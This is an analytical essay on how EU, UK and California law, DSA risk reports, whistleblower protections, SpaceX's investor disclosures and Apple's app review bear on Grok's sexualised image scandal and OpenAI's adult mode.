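The European ban is the most useful to someone who wants to stop a launch. It is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That description is accurate for an app whose only purpose is to undress people. For a general image generator like Grok,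 the important part is the ban on selling a system "without reasonable safety measures," as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes it.

If this rule had applied in December 2025, X's safety teams could have written that merging the image editor into X would put a system on the European market without reasonable safeguards, and attached the results of a few hundred test prompts. The product team would then have had to explain what its safeguards were and why they were reasonable.

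The AI Act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, so 7% would be about $1.3 billion. If regulators counted only its AI business, which had revenue of $3.2 billion, the figure would be about $224 million, which is still large enough to concern a chief financial officer.

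Lawyers will argue about what counts as reasonable. At the volume Grok reached in January, a filter that stopped 95% of attempts would still let through thousands of pictures. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2. The ban itself is only days old, so nobody knows how strictly they will apply it.

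The Take It Down Act mostly helps after an image is published. A company that can't process removal requests within 48 hours risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, which gives trust and safety staff a strong case for more people and better tools. They have a weaker case against launching an image tool. The Act also defines intimate images narrowly, covering nudity, sexual acts and certain images involving sexual fluids. An ordinary picture of a clothed woman whom Grok has put in a bikini would usually fall outside that definition, so a large share of the pictures that caused the scandal might have been lawful under the Act.

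British law is broader, because an image can count as intimate when only underwear covers the person's breasts, genitals or buttocks. The offence of creating fake images applies to the person who makes or requests one, but does not explicitly cover the company that supplies the tool. The Online Safety Act separately requires platforms to keep illegal images from spreading. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. A deadline like this can help a safety team get funding for a project that managers have been postponing.

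California's governor signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, the day before Sam Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT. As signed, the law forbids a company to let anyone, including adults, use a companion chatbot unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's advisers feared a "sexy suicide coach," and someone with that fear can now ask for the protocol the law requires. But the law doesn't set a standard for how well the protocol must work during a romantic conversation.

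The law's protections against sexual content are weaker. For users it knows to be minors, the company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing explicit images or telling them directly to engage in sexual conduct. It must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An explicit written story about two people on a train is neither an image nor an instruction to the reader. OpenAI's adult mode was going to be text only, so a fifteen-year-old who got past the age gate could have read such a story without OpenAI necessarily breaking this part of the law. A company that never tries to estimate ages can also say it did not know a user was a minor, which puts companies that do estimate ages at a legal disadvantage.

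None of these laws stops a company from offering erotica to adults or a companion chatbot that acts jealous. The law now gives considerable force to objections to sexual images of real people, but hardly any to objections to chatbots that act romantically toward adult users.

### X's risk reports left out Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a general safety review. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, gender equality and people's well-being. They must do this every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit.

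The Act's requirement for a compliance officer could help safety staff more than a ban would. The officer must be independent of the product teams, report directly to the company's top management, and be able to warn it about risks. The company can't remove the head of compliance without top management's approval. This doesn't give an objector a veto, but it does give them a named person to write to, who has a legal reason to pass the message on.

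The process only works if the company puts the risky product in the report. Vergnolle found in December 2026 that none of the three annual reports X had published mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of the three versions of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. She is a researcher summarising a study that has not yet appeared, and the Commission has not ruled on the point. X could argue that Grok is a separate service with an account on the platform, but that argument seems weak when Grok answers publicly under users' posts and edits the photographs in them.

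She also found that X treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of keeping children off the platform or checking their ages. That approach does not protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph a stranger uploads. One report described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but judged that X had the risk under control, and classed its spread as a "low risk item."

The low rating may have been honest. Companies often rate a risk after allowing for their safeguards, and checking uploads against known abuse images may have seemed enough before Grok could generate new ones. A review of Grok before the December merger should have caught the gap, since X's staff were reportedly warning about the same problem. The document that regulators and auditors would read had no section on Grok, so those warnings had no obvious place in it.

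Enforcement has also been slow. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024, and imposed a fine of €120 million on December 5, 2025. That case concerned misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. X and the other parties challenged the fine in February 2026, and their challenge was still pending in June. An executive deciding in late December whether to launch Grok's image editor would therefore have known that the earlier case had taken two years and led to a fine of about 4% of the AI business's annual revenue, which X could still challenge.

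### Which warnings the law protects

An objector also needs to know whether she can lose her job for speaking. Most people in these disputes worked for companies based in California, where two laws matter most.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this much as OpenAI's framework defines severe harm, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as one involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53, for instance by making false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But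 it covers only employees whose job is to assess or deal with critical safety incidents. It does not protect a product policy lead who objects to erotica, because erotica is not a catastrophic risk and handling critical safety incidents is not her job.

California's general labour law is more useful here. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes, even if mistakenly, to be a violation of a law or regulation. She can report it to a government agency, a manager above her, or a colleague with authority to investigate, so an internal memo counts. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

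That last rule could decide a case where both sides have a plausible story, as in most of the dismissals at xAI and OpenAI. It also gives employees a reason to put their objections in legal terms. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that the complaint, evidently Devin Kim's, cites warnings about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks. Discrimination is often illegal, but neglecting safety in general may not be. Published accounts of Ryan Beiermeister's objections at OpenAI mention users' well-being and child safety but not illegality, so it is unclear whether this law would have covered those objections.

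The table shows how the two laws would probably treat four warnings that an employee might send to her manager.

| Warning | SB 53 | General labour law |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help someone build a biological weapon | Protected, if her job covers such risks | Only if she also suspects a violation of law |
| The image editor will produce CSAM | Not protected | Protected |
| The age gate treats 12% of minors as adults | Not protected | Depends on what the company has promised and which laws apply |
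| Adults will become emotionally dependent on the chatbot | Not protected | Probably not protected |

The third row shows how a warning can gain legal force without a new statute. Consumer protection laws forbid companies to mislead the public about their products, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had done so. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers, an employee who reports that it isn't may be reporting a deceptive practice. A warning about dependence could gain protection in the same way if the company had publicly claimed that its companions were good for mental health. Companies therefore take a legal risk when they advertise safety, but if they make no safety claims, their employees have less to cite.

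British law would better protect someone who gave the fourth warning. It covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that speaking up is in the public interest, whether or not the danger involves a crime. A psychologist employed in London who warned that lonely users might harm themselves could plausibly qualify. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, so an engineer in Dublin who reports that an image generator lacks reasonable safeguards now has protection under them.

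The California laws protect reports to the state and to people inside the company, but not to journalists or nonprofits. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, a nonprofit. The laws might not have helped him even if he had been reporting a crime.

The law now gives an employee more protection when she reports a minor breach of a regulation than when she correctly warns that a lawful product will hurt a great many people. That is a strange place to draw the line, though there are reasons to leave some warnings unprotected. If every prediction of harm brought special protection from dismissal, companies would find it hard to remove frequent objectors, including those who were bad at their jobs. Emotional dependence is also hard to define in a statute.

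### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, a few weeks after the image scandal, and then prepared to sell shares to the public. American law required it to describe the main risks of its business, including those from the chatbot. Reuters saw an early version of the prospectus in April, and SpaceX published it on May 20 as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The June version names "Spicy" Imagine Mode and "Unhinged" Voice Mode as features designed for "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs." SpaceX says they are meant to give users more flexibility and control, but it lists risks including explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery." It also warns that the modes could bring lawsuits, drive away users or advertisers, and limit where it can sell its products, and that new laws might force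 it to "modify, restrict, or discontinue certain features (including less constrained modes)."

X's safety staff had reportedly given much the same warning in 2025, when it was still an internal opinion that a manager could ignore. By June 2026 the company had put the warning in a signed prospectus and filed it with a regulator. Anyone at xAI who objects to a looser mode can now quote that prospectus, and the company would struggle to claim in a later lawsuit that it had not foreseen the danger.

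But the main purpose of such a list is to protect the company. Satter, Wang and Dastin (2026), reporting for Reuters on the April version, noted that these disclosures help shield companies from liability and don't mean that each outcome is expected. An investor who buys shares after reading that Grok may produce non-consensual images would struggle to claim later that the company hid the risk. Lawyers also tend to include every risk they can think of, and this one appears alongside warnings about rocket explosions and the economics of the Moon.

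The prospectus also shows that SpaceX had set aside $530 million by the end of 2025 for legal losses that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. The company did not divide the sum between cases, and it said it could not estimate its losses in other matters. The lawsuits it lists over Grok's images did not begin until January 2026. Some of the $530 million may still concern Grok's images, but the prospectus doesn't establish that any of it does.

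Other disputes could account for much of the money. In April 2025 a jury awarded $105 million against X in a patent case that began when the company was still called Twitter, and the court later added $67 million in interest. The European fine of €120 million was worth roughly $140 million. SpaceX doesn't say whether it set aside the full amount for both, but if it did, they would account for about $312 million and leave $218 million for everything else.

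By August the total had fallen by a third, to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The company may have paid some claims or revised its estimates. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists Grok's sexualised deepfakes, privacy and intellectual property among the subjects of the litigation. Even if the whole $530 million had concerned Grok, it would have been about 0.03% of SpaceX's expected $1.75 trillion valuation at its public offering. SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on equipment and other capital projects in 2025.

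Some OpenAI investors reportedly questioned adult mode shortly before the company shelved it, when OpenAI still needed a great deal of outside money and was considering a public offering. SpaceX also needed money, but investors there who objected to Spicy mode would have had little power. The company told buyers of its shares that Elon Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of a majority of the board, so shareholders who dislike Spicy mode can do little more than sell their shares or write to the company.

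Musk's own pay did not encourage caution either. In November 2025, a month before the image editor reached X, he received an award tied to xAI's value, with milestones from $213 billion to $1.3 trillion. It also required the company to raise at least $2 billion and Musk to stay in his job. SpaceX describes no safety condition. SpaceX did not terminate the award until March 2026, so the award was in place throughout the scandal.

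There is little sign that disclosure changed the product. The main restrictions on Grok's images date from January, before investors saw any prospectus. In March, Musk said that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine," according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. The article also notes that Spicy mode has gained extra safeguards and a paywall since its release. No published account traces those changes to the prospectus. Canadian researchers found Grok still generating banned content in September, three months after SpaceX warned investors about such images. SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), refers investors back to the earlier lists of risks.

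Disclosure may have had effects that outsiders can't see. To write the passage on Spicy mode, lawyers presumably had to ask engineers what the mode could produce, and somebody may have fixed a fault to avoid describing it. But the law only required SpaceX to tell investors about the danger, which it could do without changing the software.

### Apple rejects an update

Apple had more direct power over Grok than any investor did, because iPhone users generally get their apps from its App Store and Apple reviews each update. In January 2026, three Democratic senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. They wrote that ignoring X's behaviour "would make a mockery of your moderation practices" and noted that both companies had quickly removed other apps (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan urge Apple and Google to remove X*).

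X and Grok stayed in Apple's store, and Apple's response was not public until three months later, when NBC News obtained a letter the company had sent to senators. According to the letter, quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but that Grok "remained out of compliance." It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app unless the developer made further changes. Apple approved a second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

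This account comes from Apple, which was writing to politicians who had accused it of ignoring the problem, so it had a reason to sound firm. If the account is accurate, Apple is the only reviewer known to have refused a version of Grok because of its sexual images. Unlike X's safety teams, Apple had the power to approve or reject a submission, written rules to apply, and a penalty that xAI could not ignore. SpaceX later told investors that losing access to an app store could materially limit its ability to distribute its apps.

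The episode would also have helped anyone inside xAI who wanted tighter limits. In early January, they would have had to argue for those limits while downloads were rising. After the rejection, they could have said that the next update would not reach iPhone users until xAI fixed the image generator, and the growth team would have wanted it fixed as much as they did.

But Apple's standard does not seem to have been very high. NBC News found in April that Grok was still publicly generating sexualised images, including of actors and pop stars, as Satter and colleagues reported. Apple may have tested only the most obvious requests, or xAI's fixes may have weakened after approval. A chatbot runs mostly on its maker's servers, so the company can loosen its restrictions without submitting a new version of the app.

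Apple also had reasons to avoid a public fight. It earns commission on subscriptions sold through its store, and xAI had sued it in August 2025, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT over rivals. Removing Grok five months later would have given Musk an example to cite in court. Apple avoided that fight by keeping the warning private, but this left X's users, regulators and most of xAI's staff unaware that a reviewer had found the app in breach of Apple's rules.

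An app store is an odd institution to rely on for this. Apple answers to its shareholders, publishes few of the reasons for its decisions, and could use the same power against a political cartoon or a gay romance novel. Its approval is also required only for the app, not for Grok's website, where WIRED found dozens of deepfakes of celebrities in June.
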